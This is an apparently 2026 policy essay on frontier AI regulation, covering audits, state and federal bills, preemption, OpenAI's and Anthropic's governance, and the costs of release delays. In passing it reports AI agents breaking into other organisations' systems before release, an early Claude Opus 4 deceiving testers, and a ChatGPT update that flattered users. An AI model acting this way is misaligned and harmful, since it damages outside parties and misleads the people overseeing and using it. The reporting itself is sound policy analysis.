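*Frontier AI Regulation*, a 2023 paper by Markus Anderljung, Joslyn Barnhart and colleagues, gave three reasons for governments to intervene early. A model may have dangerous abilities that nobody expects. Its developer may be unable to prevent misuse after release. Dangerous abilities can also spread quickly, because others may copy, steal or reproduce the model. The paper proposed safety standards, reporting duties and ways to make companies comply, possibly including licences. The incidents of 2026 suggest that officials may need to act earlier still, because agents broke into other organisations' systems before any release.

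Competition is another reason, since a rule can bind companies that are afraid to slow down alone. Schiff told a technology conference that there was "too much of a collective action problem" for companies to police themselves, according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking the U.S. government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI development, according to the Office of Rep. George Whitesides.

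Some supporters think there is very little time. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) quotes the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who sees roughly a one-third chance of superintelligence within a year on the current path. Forecasts like this are judgements, and other experts expect much slower progress. But a legislature that waited to see who was right might not have time to create an agency, hire its staff and write its rules.

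Amodei now wants a law to slow the use of new models in AI research through a compulsory wait, which would apply whether or not anyone had found a danger. His second essay on pacing the frontier, from 30 November, goes further here than Anthropic's draft bill, which would mainly let the government halt a model when catastrophe was imminent. Lawyers at Baker Botts had summarised the draft by 5 November in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

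### The objections and the best replies

Large companies can use regulation to keep out smaller ones. They can afford lawyers and audits, and may help write the rules, as Anthropic has done with its draft. In November, critics from across the AI debate signed a statement saying Anthropic had "lobbied for self-serving regulation". Lawmakers can reply that they are targeting the largest companies. Under the July FRONTIER Act, only developers with at least $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in recent AI spending would have needed continuing checks by an IVO. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an online analysis of the bill, estimated that there were roughly five such developers.

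The July bill would still have required an annual audit from developers with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years. A $1 million audit would cost a company with the minimum revenue 2 per cent of that revenue, compared with 0.002 per cent for one earning $50 billion. A company spending over $300 million a year on AI can afford this. A licence requirement could be a bigger barrier, because a new company may not survive a long wait for approval. Emergency powers are less likely to protect the leading companies, since they would apply mainly to companies with the most capable models.

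Presidents and governors could also abuse these powers to punish companies they dislike or reward their friends. The June export controls show that this is a real danger, whatever the administration's motives. They also show that officials can already halt a model without a law that says what they must prove. A good law would require written reasons, limit how long an order could last and let a court review it quickly. It would also have to do what Anthropic's draft attempts and stop officials from using other laws to avoid those limits. Otherwise, it would give officials a new power without limiting the ones they already have.

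Dean Ball objects that officials do not know enough to write good standards. In Hyperdimensional, he adds that advanced AI will change which standards are possible and desirable, so early rules may become outdated. FRONTIER addresses this by leaving much of the work to private verifiers, but developers might choose a lenient one. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that government evaluators could be faster and more independent while there are only about five frontier developers. Congress would have to fund them, and a June 2026 draft bill offered CAISI $300 million over three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Ball's objection is stronger against licensing than against emergency orders, because officials need less knowledge to stop an agent that is attacking a hospital than to decide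 how every company should train its models.

Trump's main concern is that slowing American companies would help China. A short shutdown of one dangerous model should do the United States little harm, because a model its makers cannot control is not much of an advantage, but a long cap on research at every American company could do far more. Supporters of a cap can answer that speed does not guarantee a lead if Chinese hackers can steal the results. That is a good argument for better security, but it doesn't show that a cap would be safe if China continued its own research. The best answer would be an agreement with China that both sides could verify, and the current talks between the two countries are far from producing one.

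American courts may strike down some of these powers. Developers could argue that an order against publishing a model restricts free speech, since a federal appeals court held in 2000 that the constitution protects computer source code. They could also object to a shutdown without a hearing, but in 1981 the Supreme Court upheld a law that let officials close dangerous surface mines at once and hold the hearing afterwards. An AI law would probably have the best chance of surviving a challenge if it covered real emergencies, gave companies a prompt hearing and targeted what a model does rather than the content of its output. Limits on research would need a different defence, because they would restrict ordinary work before anyone had shown that it was about to cause harm.

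California also faces the argument that one state should not regulate a national industry. The Supreme Court gave states considerable freedom in 2023, when it upheld California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although most of the farms were in other states. But a shutdown order could affect other states much more than a rule about pork, so a legal challenge is likely.

### Should federal law override state law?

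Congress can override state laws, which is called preemption. Technology companies want a single national rule because different state rules are expensive to follow. The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois are currently similar enough that complying with all three is a modest burden. That burden would grow if states set different safety standards or different caps on research. If California ordered a shutdown, people in other states could also lose a service, although they have no vote in California.

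Opponents worry that Congress would replace working state laws with weak federal ones. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a larger bill (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). Another attempt to block state AI laws, in a defence bill, also failed. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband funding from states whose AI laws it considered too burdensome, and several states objected.

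Trahan and Obernolte first proposed a three-year freeze on state laws about how companies build models. Their July bill narrowed the freeze to laws on the catastrophic risks that the federal law would cover. That change won the support of Public Knowledge, a consumer group, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation still objected to overriding state safeguards and complained that the bill gave whistleblowers no way to report violations.

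Trahan's November version would set a federal minimum and let states go further. This would prevent Congress from weakening California's law but give companies less of the uniformity they want, which may be one reason Obernolte has not signed on. Anthropic's draft would still override state and local rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. If Congress does override state laws, it could at least keep each one in force until the matching federal rule takes effect.

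### The 18-month gap

Most of the SAFE AI Act would not take effect until 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it in March 2027, companies might not have to meet its main safety standards until September 2028, and several generations of models could appear before then. Wiblin thinks limits on recursive self-improvement must be in place within nine months.

The delay would give the agency time to hire experts, consult the public and write standards, and give companies time to comply. A rushed rule might require the wrong safeguard or be struck down in court. The July FRONTIER Act allowed only 180 days for its main rules, but it required less of the government because private verifiers would do most of the checking.

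Congress could make some duties take effect sooner, because companies can report incidents, preserve records and admit evaluators before the government has finished its standards. In the meantime, the law could hold each company to its own published safety framework and forbid it to weaken the framework without permission. The SAFE AI Act's emergency powers would start almost immediately, but officials need information to use them. Without early reporting duties, companies might not have to tell the government that a dangerous model exists until more than a year after the Commerce secretary gained the power to stop it.

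## Do audits and rules change what companies do?

Audits have changed how companies behave, but mostly where auditors measured that behavior and published the results. Much of the evidence comes from older industries and simpler AI, because frontier developers have had legal duties for less than two years.

### Face analysis

The 2018 audit that found high error rates for darker-skinned women covered facial-analysis software from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the audit in August 2018. All three companies had released new versions within seven months of the first audit, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Amazon's software, which the first audit had not covered, got the gender of these women wrong 31.4 per cent of the time, and software from Kairos,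 also new to the audit, did so 22.5 per cent of the time.

The publicity probably helped, but the comparison cannot prove it, because there were no earlier results to show whether Amazon and Kairos were improving too. The three named companies may also have tuned their products to this particular test.

A later study, *Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020), suggests that companies fixed what the auditors had measured and little else. In October 2019, the researchers tested software from three companies on photographs of 80 celebrities. Microsoft and Amazon had faced public audits of how well their software identified gender, and had since released new versions. On that task, their accuracy for the best-served and worst-served groups differed by half a percentage point or less. The gap at Clarifai, which had not faced such an audit, was 19.1 points. But for estimating age, which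 the earlier audits had not tested, the gaps at Microsoft and Amazon were about 29 points.

IBM stopped developing facial recognition in 2020. *Two-Face* (2021), an audit of facial recognition software, counts this among the good effects of the earlier audits. But IBM announced the decision during nationwide protests over racism in policing, so the audits were at most one of its reasons.

Frontier developers might also fix a weakness after outsiders publish it but neglect similar ones. They may have less reason to fix it at all than face analysis companies did, because better accuracy made face analysis easier to sell, while a safeguard that delays a release costs money.

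### New York's hiring law

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to pay for an independent bias audit every year, publish the results and tell applicants about the tool. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of each sex and race. If it selects 50 per cent of men and 40 per cent of women, the ratio is 0.8. American regulators have traditionally treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but the city's law does not set a minimum.

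For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in late 2023, spending up to half an hour on each. They found 18 audits and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, only 14 had published an audit.

The other employers may not have been breaking the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or lets it overrule other conclusions. Each employer decides whether that describes its own hiring, so two employers could use the same software and reach opposite answers. Of the 26 that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. An outsider who finds no audit therefore cannot tell whether the employer is breaking the law or exempt from it.

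Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits were below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market score below 0.8, and some had clients who paid for an audit and then did not publish it. Lawyers might well advise an employer not to publish, because a low ratio could help a rejected applicant sue, while the city's fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day.

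The study took place only months after the law began and drew mainly on employers that hire Cornell University graduates. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) had found 116 public audits by November 2024. That is an improvement, but nobody knows how many there should have been, or whether the law has reduced discrimination.

New York City did little to find out which employers were complying with its AI hiring law. New York State's comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), city officials found one problem in 32 published audits, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations in the same audits. The staff also made test calls to the city's complaint line, and 75 per cent never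 reached the responsible department. The department has agreed to make most of the changes the comptroller recommended.

Frontier AI laws partly avoid the flaw in the hiring law, because a developer above the computing power or revenue threshold cannot easily claim to be below it. But the developer is still the first to judge whether an event counts as a critical safety incident. If it decides that the event does not count, officials may receive no report and have no way of knowing that they should ask for one.

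### Audits of the largest platforms

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor gives an opinion on whether the company has complied with each of its legal duties. If an opinion is not fully positive, the company must say what it will change or explain why it will not.

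KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the first two rounds.

| Opinion on each duty | 2024 audits | 2025 audits |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

The apparent progress is uncertain because KPMG audits some of the platforms and the second round included four that were new to the system. The percentages also appear to leave out duties on which the auditor gave no opinion, because the other three categories add up to 100 per cent. A company could therefore improve the figures by hiring an auditor that gave no opinion on the hardest duties.

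The social network X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, found that X had not properly assessed or reduced the risks from its service. No other auditor in the first round gave negative opinions on these duties. According to Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, X refused to follow FTI's recommendations, arguing that the European Commission was still investigating and might interpret the law differently. X then replaced FTI with BDO, which gave no opinion on matters under investigation. In the second round, X did not receive a negative opinion on any individual duty.

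BDO was following guidance from an industry group of auditors, who worry about contradicting the Commission. X was also free to change auditors, and some other EU laws require companies to do so periodically. But the system's second year gave the public less information about X than its first.

Google reported making more changes. Google's *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025) covers 352 duties across five services, on which the accounting firm EY gave 21 negative opinions. Google said it had already fixed 18 of the problems when it published the report. Nine of these related to the previous year's audit, which is some evidence that the company acted on EY's findings.

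Many of the problems were modest. EY found, for example, that YouTube had not published 24 of its 33 sets of terms in every official EU language. One set was missing in 16 languages, and YouTube translated it. The other 23 were missing in two languages, and Google promised only to assess them and act if necessary. Translations would help people who speak those languages, but would not show whether YouTube recommends harmful videos to them.

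Auditors have not found a convincing way to check how platforms' algorithms behave. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) examined the first round of audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, focusing on recommendations, targeted advertising and the protection of children. The auditors used inconsistent methods and often lacked technical depth. They borrowed their techniques from financial auditing, where a control that works today will probably work tomorrow. Solarova and colleagues prefer to simulate users and record what the platform shows them. Relying on a platform's own explanations can mislead an auditor. In an earlier experiment they cite, TikTok told accounts that had never commented on anything that it had chosen 34 per cent of their videos because they had commented on similar ones.

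Companies' own risk reports have not improved much either, at least on elections. EPD's *The Digital Services Act*, an analysis by a European network of pro-democracy groups and the Civil Liberties Union for Europe, compared the first two rounds and found no meaningful change in how platforms described and addressed threats to elections and public debate. A third round came out in late 2026. The documents are so long and legalistic that *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) introduced an AI search tool to help people read them.

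The Commission can punish companies whatever their auditors say, but it works slowly. KPMG counted 15 investigations under the act by January 2026. Only three had ended, one with a fine and two with binding promises. The Commission aims to finish evaluating the whole act by November 2027, according to *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes* (The Brussels Times, 2026).

The European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large search engine under the Digital Services Act in August 2026, so the Act's stricter duties will apply to OpenAI from January, according to National Law Review's *European Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, and Roblox Under the Digital Services Act* (2026). OpenAI will have to assess risks such as illegal content and harm to children's wellbeing, but the Act's audits are unlikely to reveal much about an unreleased model that breaks out of a test.

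### Accountants and aircraft

There is stronger evidence that someone should check the auditors. The PCAOB, the American board that inspects auditors, wanted to inspect foreign firms too, but China and several European countries refused to let its inspectors in. In a 2016 study, the accounting scholar Phillip Lamoreaux compared auditors in those countries with auditors the board could inspect.

Before the inspections began, the two groups did work of similar quality. Afterwards, auditors subject to inspection warned more often that a client might go out of business, and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating profits. Each country decided whether to admit inspectors, so other differences between the countries may explain part of the result. The increase in warnings also doesn't show that the warnings became more accurate.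 Still, like the Gujarat factory experiment, the study suggests that auditors become stricter when someone may re-check their work.

In aviation, the evidence covers a much longer period. Arnold Barnett of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a colleague estimated in 2024 that an airline passenger's risk of being killed on a flight fell 39-fold, from 1 in 350,000 in 1968–1977 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. Regulation doesn't explain all of this improvement, because engines, navigation and weather forecasting also got better, and airlines lose customers when their planes crash.

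Some individual rules had a clearer effect. In the early 1970s, pilots repeatedly flew working aircraft into hillsides they had not seen. In 1974 the Federal Aviation Administration ordered US airlines to install equipment that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground, and these crashes became much rarer. It helped that investigators had many similar crashes to study, engineers could agree on what the equipment should do, and the same types of aircraft stayed in service for decades.

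Frontier AI does not yet have these advantages. Auditors lack agreed standards, a model may be out of date before an investigation ends, and there have been few serious accidents to compare. The effect of even a very effective law might therefore be hard to detect in accident records. Suppose five developers each have a 2 per cent chance of a disaster every year, and a law halves that chance. The probability of ten years with no disaster would rise from 36 per cent to 61 per cent, so a disaster-free decade would be only weak evidence that the law had worked.

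Near misses are more common than accidents, so regulators could learn from them sooner. But the number of reported near misses may rise because a law makes companies look harder, even as the companies become safer. Officials would need to know how much testing and monitoring each company did to interpret the count.

### California's first year

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, but there is little public evidence of its effects. Incident reports are confidential, so the public does not know how many the state has received or whether any led a company to change something.

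The law's effect on developers' published safety frameworks is hard to isolate, because several developers had published theirs before they had to and the EU's rules apply to many of the same companies. The gaps that the AI Safety Index found in mid-2026 suggest that the law required publication without making every framework precise enough to be useful.

In November, Singer and colleagues wrote that California still had to decide, among other things, how detailed the frameworks should be, which companies the rules should cover and how officials should sort incident reports. A law only ten months old could not fairly be expected to have settled all this. SB 53's penalties also remain largely untested, because the attorney general's lawsuit against OpenAI relies on older laws.

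A better study would score the same companies' frameworks before and after January 2026 (Stelling and colleagues scored them once, in 2025) and include developers that the law does not cover. It would also check whether companies followed the new text, since they might improve the document without changing any decisions.

### Releases that outsiders changed

The most direct measure of outside evaluators' influence is whether their findings affect a release. In 2025 Apollo Research tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and advised the company not to deploy it, even internally, because it deceived people so readily in tests. Anthropic released a later version and said it had largely fixed the problem. Anthropic's own tests had also found serious faults in early versions, so the company might have made the same changes without Apollo.

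Government testing has also led to changes in safeguards. In 2025 British and American officials found weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on the web. OpenAI fixed them, but the findings did not keep the product off the market.

OpenAI wrote in 2025 that outside assessments had shaped its deployment decisions. Its clearest example was the outside review that changed its gpt-oss tests. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, it asked experts to try biological scenarios on a version that would answer any request and to score how much the answers would help a novice, then included their views in its assessment before launch. But it did not name any release that an outsider had delayed or stopped.

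Companies have also delayed models on their own judgement, which is not evidence that outside evaluation works. OpenAI postponed the gpt-oss models in July 2025 to run more safety tests, and Anthropic has delayed training its next model to improve security and alignment. But companies do not always act on their testers' concerns. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT excessively flattering, although some of its testers had thought the model seemed slightly off. It withdrew the update within days, after users complained.

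In June 2026, the government used export controls to force the withdrawal of Mythos 5 and Fable 5. This shows that a government with legal power can take a model off the market quickly, but not that an audit would have had the same result.

These cases are too few to show how often evaluators change a release, and companies have more reason to publicise a problem they fixed than advice they ignored. For each release, developers could publish what outside evaluators recommended, when, and what they did in response.

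## Can accountability make AI beneficial, or only less harmful?

An evaluator who stops a dangerous release prevents harm but doesn't create a benefit, such as a new medicine. A developer could pass every audit and still sell its best model only to the few firms that can pay the most.

Accountability might do more than prevent harm if it makes cautious customers willing to use AI, ties companies to a public purpose, spreads the gains or gives more people a say in what AI is for. It can also reduce the benefits, because checks delay useful products.

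### Would a hospital trust an audited model?

A hospital that wants AI to summarise patients' notes needs to know whether the model invents symptoms, whether the developer might change it without warning and whether someone could steal the notes. If 1,000 hospitals each spent $100,000 to find out, they would spend $100 million, mostly repeating one another's work. An auditor they all trusted could do the shared part for much less. Insurers and public agencies have the same problem, and an agency must also be able to defend its choice to the public.

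There is little direct evidence that audits speed up the adoption of AI. In a 2025 survey of 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, 66 per cent of respondents used AI regularly but only 46 per cent were willing to trust it, so distrust does not stop everyday use. Distrust may matter more in hospitals, where a mistake can kill someone.

Electronic health records are a closer comparison. In 2009 Congress offered American hospitals and doctors billions of dollars to adopt them, but only if they used certified software. The share of hospitals with at least a basic system rose from 9 per cent in 2008 to 84 per cent in 2015. The money probably caused most of this increase, although hospitals could tell from the certification which products would qualify.

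Certification also misled some buyers. In 2017 eClinicalWorks, a large seller of this software, paid $155 million to settle claims that it had cheated. The American government said the software was supposed to handle a full set of standard drug codes, but the company had programmed in only the ones it needed to pass the test.

A seal of approval can even attract untrustworthy companies. Benjamin Edelman, then at Harvard Business School, found that websites with TRUSTe, a well-known privacy seal, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as websites without it. Untrustworthy sites had more to gain from the seal, and it was too easy to get.

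Buyers of frontier AI may also think that a certificate covers more than the auditors examined. A developer could pass the audits Illinois will require from 2028 even if its model summarised patients' notes badly. A useful certificate would name the uses it covers, but hospitals would still have to test the model on their own work.

### What a public purpose requires

Directors of an ordinary company generally have to put shareholders' financial interests first. In La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis gives the sale of Twitter as an example. Elon Musk offered so much money that Twitter's directors would have breached their duty by refusing, even if they had thought he was the wrong person to run the company.

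OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware public benefit corporations, so their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the public benefit named in its charter. The law does not specify how much weight each deserves. It generally protects directors who were well informed, had no conflict of interest and made a choice that a sensible person could defend. Anthropic has told investors that it may delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its purpose, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, but the law would seldom require it to do so.

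Only shareholders, not patients or displaced workers, can sue directors for failing to balance these interests. They need 2 per cent of the shares, or $2 million worth if the company is listed and that is less. At a listed company worth $1.3 trillion, $2 million is about 0.00015 per cent, so many investors would qualify to sue. But they bought their shares to make money, and few will sue directors for putting profit ahead of other interests. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* presents the company's trust as a way to give directors the accountability and incentives to balance these interests.

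### The charity above OpenAI

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and its directors had no duty to increase investors' profits. They were therefore legally free to fire Sam Altman, which they did in November 2023. But he returned five days later, after pressure from Microsoft, other investors and OpenAI's staff, many of whom owned valuable equity, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*.

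In September 2025 OpenAI's chairman announced a plan for its nonprofit to control a public benefit corporation and hold a stake in it worth more than $100 billion (Taylor, 2025, *Statement on OpenAI’s Nonprofit and PBC*). OpenAI completed the change in October. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of the company and the power to appoint and remove its directors.

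State attorneys general had a say in OpenAI's restructuring because they enforce, on the public's behalf, the rule that a charity must use its assets for its charitable purpose. Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California agreed not to oppose the restructuring if OpenAI accepted certain conditions. On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only its mission, not shareholders' profits. A committee of the foundation, separate from the staff group whose safety advice OpenAI's leaders can override, can stop the release of a model. OpenAI must also notify the attorneys general before it makes major changes to its governance.

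People who own no shares in OpenAI can therefore enforce its purpose. But the conditions are much firmer on safety than on benefit. An attorney general could object if the company ignored the safety committee, but would struggle to prove that it had done too little to cure diseases. The foundation's and the company's boards also started with almost the same members. Only Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sat on the foundation's board but not the company's. Bonta's November lawsuit relies on other laws, so it may not show how strong the agreement is.

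### Anthropic's trust after the listing

Anthropic was never a charity, so no attorney general supervises its purpose in the same way. It relies instead on the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to have five trustees. Anthropic says they own no equity and do not share in the profits. The trust holds one special share, which lets it elect and remove a majority of the board. It cannot fire Dario Amodei directly, but it could elect directors who would.

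Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.3 trillion, Hashim and colleagues reported. Public shareholders have little control. The seven founders jointly hold a share that carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters, including the election of some of the directors. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), this arrangement will last until about three years after the number of founders at the company falls below three.

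The trust's majority may be weaker than it sounds. HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, a partly AI-written summary of news reports, describes a seven-member board. The trust elects three directors and the other shareholders elect three. The trust nominates the seventh, but the board's nominating committee must agree, and the founders are likely to control that committee. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to do the committee's work. It exempts companies controlled by a single shareholder, and Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's power over the board. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic is using the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee.

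Others can also overrule the trust. Under the original design, a large enough majority of stockholders could change its terms without the trustees' consent (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023). *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a 2024 essay, complained that Anthropic had not published the details or shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. The prospectus revealed much more, and Mowshowitz concludes from it in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

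There are good reasons to allow this. EIN Presswire's *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, a summary of an academic paper, warns that guardians who answer to nobody may do too much as well as too little. When Unilever bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it let independent directors protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 the directors announced that they would not renew the licence to sell the ice cream in Israel. Unilever lost billions in market value in the fight that followed, then gave the Israeli licensee permanent rights to sell it, the opposite of what the directors wanted.

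An override would protect Anthropic from trustees like these, but it would also protect the founders, whom the trust may one day need to restrain. It would be safer if an outsider, such as an attorney general or a court, had to approve any attempt to overrule the trustees.

| Duty | Who can enforce it | How |
|---|---|---|
| Either company's duty to balance interests | Shareholders with enough stock | Sue the directors |
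| OpenAI's charitable mission | Attorneys general of Delaware and California | Investigate, sue, or hold OpenAI to the 2025 conditions |
| OpenAI's safety duties | The foundation's safety committee | Stop a release |
| Anthropic's public purpose | The trustees | Replace directors |
| The trustees' own duties | Under the 2023 design, Anthropic and large long-term shareholders | Go to court |

### Sharing the gains

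A company can follow its stated purpose and still leave most of the gains with its owners and customers. Anthropic plans to give 5 per cent of its shares to a public benefit fund, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*. The shares would be worth $65 billion on paper at the listing valuation. The money could go to charities, directly to particular groups of people, or towards easing AI's effects on jobs. The founders have also pledged to donate 80 per cent of their own equity.

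Musk suggested giving the fund's shares directly to the public. Divided among everyone in the world, $65 billion comes to about $8 each, so the money would probably do more good if the fund spent it on a few large problems. But Anthropic will own the fund and has not yet explained who will run it. The fund is due to receive another 2 per cent of the shares each time the company's value rises by half, but only if the board agrees. A windfall clause, which researchers proposed in 2020, would be firmer because a company would bind itself in advance to give away a set share of any enormous profits.

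Governments can share access to AI hardware as well as money. California's SB 53 provides for CalCompute, a public computing service that would let researchers and others use hardware they could not otherwise afford. The law did not fund it. According to CalMatters, the governor's expert panel suggested adding a surcharge to the fees AI companies pay their auditors.

A surcharge on audits would not raise much. If five developers each spent $5 million a year on audits, a 10 per cent surcharge would raise $2.5 million, enough for 50 chips if each cost $50,000 to buy and install. The surcharge would also add more to the price of a thorough audit than to that of a superficial one. A charge of 0.1 per cent on a single developer's $50 billion in revenue would raise $50 million, 20 times as much, without discouraging anyone from paying for scrutiny.

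Auditors could check whether a company had handed over the money or computing time it promised, but it is much harder to check whether the contribution did any good. If a developer claimed that its model had improved rural clinics, auditors would need to compare patients at clinics that had the model with patients at similar clinics that did not. They would count recoveries and missed diagnoses, not how often staff logged in. They would also need to find out who was left out and whether anyone was worse off.

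Delaware law requires a public benefit corporation to report to its shareholders on its purpose at least every two years, but the corporation can choose its own measures and need not hire an outsider to check them. Anthropic has promised a public-benefit report, which will be more useful if the company names its measures before it knows the results. In its prospectus, the company uses the phrase "Company Purpose" 42 times, according to the Los Angeles Times, but warns that it may not achieve that purpose.

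### Who decides what counts as a benefit?

A faster coding assistant may benefit a software company and put a junior programmer out of work. Whether that counts as progress depends partly on whom you ask. According to HeadTopics, Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told reporters that people inside Silicon Valley's echo chambers may not even ask the right questions about how to measure public benefit.

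Companies have tried asking the public what rules AI should follow. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, invited about 1,000 Americans to suggest rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's suggestions. About half of the ideas in the public's list overlapped with Anthropic's own rules, but participants put more emphasis on impartiality and on making the chatbot accessible to everyone. Anthropic trained a model on the public's list and found it less biased than a comparison model and about as capable. However, the participants came from one country, Anthropic chose the question, and it did not have to use the list in its products.

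This kind of consultation is not accountability in Bovens's sense. It would come closer if a company had to publish a reply to each main recommendation and auditors checked whether the company had done what it said it would. Patients, teachers or workers could also help choose the questions auditors ask.

Choosing which harms to consider already excludes some people. California's expert panel considered only catastrophic risks, not discrimination, job losses or threats to children's mental health. It argues that once the state has credentialed auditors for catastrophic risks, other harms will be easier to evaluate. That may be right, but people who suffer those other harms now will have to wait for them to be evaluated.

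Countries without a frontier developer have even less say. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created an annual dialogue on AI, open to every member state, and a panel of 40 scientists to assess the technology. Small countries can raise concerns in the dialogue, but neither body can demand a company's records. The European Union can, because developers want to sell to its customers. A poor country with few paying users has little leverage over them unless it acts with others.

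### The cost of waiting

Drug regulators can err by approving a harmful drug or by holding back a useful one. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), refused to approve the sedative thalidomide without better evidence of its safety. The drug caused severe birth defects in around 10,000 babies, mostly in countries that had allowed its sale. When regulators hold back a useful drug, people also die, but nobody can identify those it would have saved. Officials therefore tend to get more blame for approving a bad drug than for delaying a good one.

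In 1992, Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees and hire more reviewers so that it could decide faster, which gave researchers a chance to compare the two errors. The economist Tomas Philipson and his colleagues estimated in 2008 that the faster decisions had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that at most about 56,000 years had been lost to drugs that the agency approved in this period and later withdrew as unsafe. But Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, and his colleagues found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. Rushing to meet deadlines may therefore have done harm, even though the extra reviewers seem to have helped.

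The same comparison applies to a new AI model. Suppose it would be worth $4 billion a year to society beyond what existing models provide. A check that delays its release by three months then costs $1 billion in lost benefits, so it is worthwhile only if it averts more than $1 billion of expected harm. If the harm is a $50 billion accident, the check must lower the chance of one by more than two percentage points. If the check would catch only half of the models that would cause such an accident, the chance without it must be above 4 per cent.

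The result depends heavily on the size of the benefit and the length of the delay. This table shows how much a check must lower the chance of a $50 billion accident to be worthwhile, ignoring the auditors' fees.

| Yearly benefit of the new model | Two-week delay | Three-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| $400 million | 0.03 points | 0.2 points |
| $4 billion | 0.3 points | 2 points |
| $40 billion | 3 points | 20 points |

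Evaluators can shorten the delay by starting their tests during training, so that only the last ones hold up the release. A developer can also release a model early to a few hospitals or laboratories, where it could do the most good, while the checks continue.

Usually nobody knows how large the benefit or the harm is. Revenue is a poor guide to the benefit, since some customers gain far more than they pay and others gain nothing. Anthropic's customers paid it $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, yet Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, wrote in October that AI had delivered "zero financial payoff to corporate America outside of tech". The harm is even harder to estimate because there are no past AI catastrophes to count. The Standard reports that Anthropic has warned its technology could one day cure cancer or kill up to 8 billion people.

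People who want faster releases tend to treat the benefits as certain and count only harms that have already happened. People who want more caution multiply a small chance by an enormous loss, which can justify almost any delay. Both sides can get the answer they want because nobody can check the numbers they choose. A more useful test is whether the break-even figure is plausible. Someone who opposes the two-week check on the $4 billion model has to believe that it would lower the chance of a $50 billion accident by less than about 0.3 percentage points, while someone who supports the three-month check has to argue that it would lower that chance by more than two percentage points.

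The two errors also differ in how easily people can correct them. Officials can end an unnecessary delay the day they recognise it, although that comes too late for a patient who died waiting. A developer cannot withdraw a harmful model once it has published the weights, so a long check is easier to justify before publication than before the developer offers the same model through its own servers.
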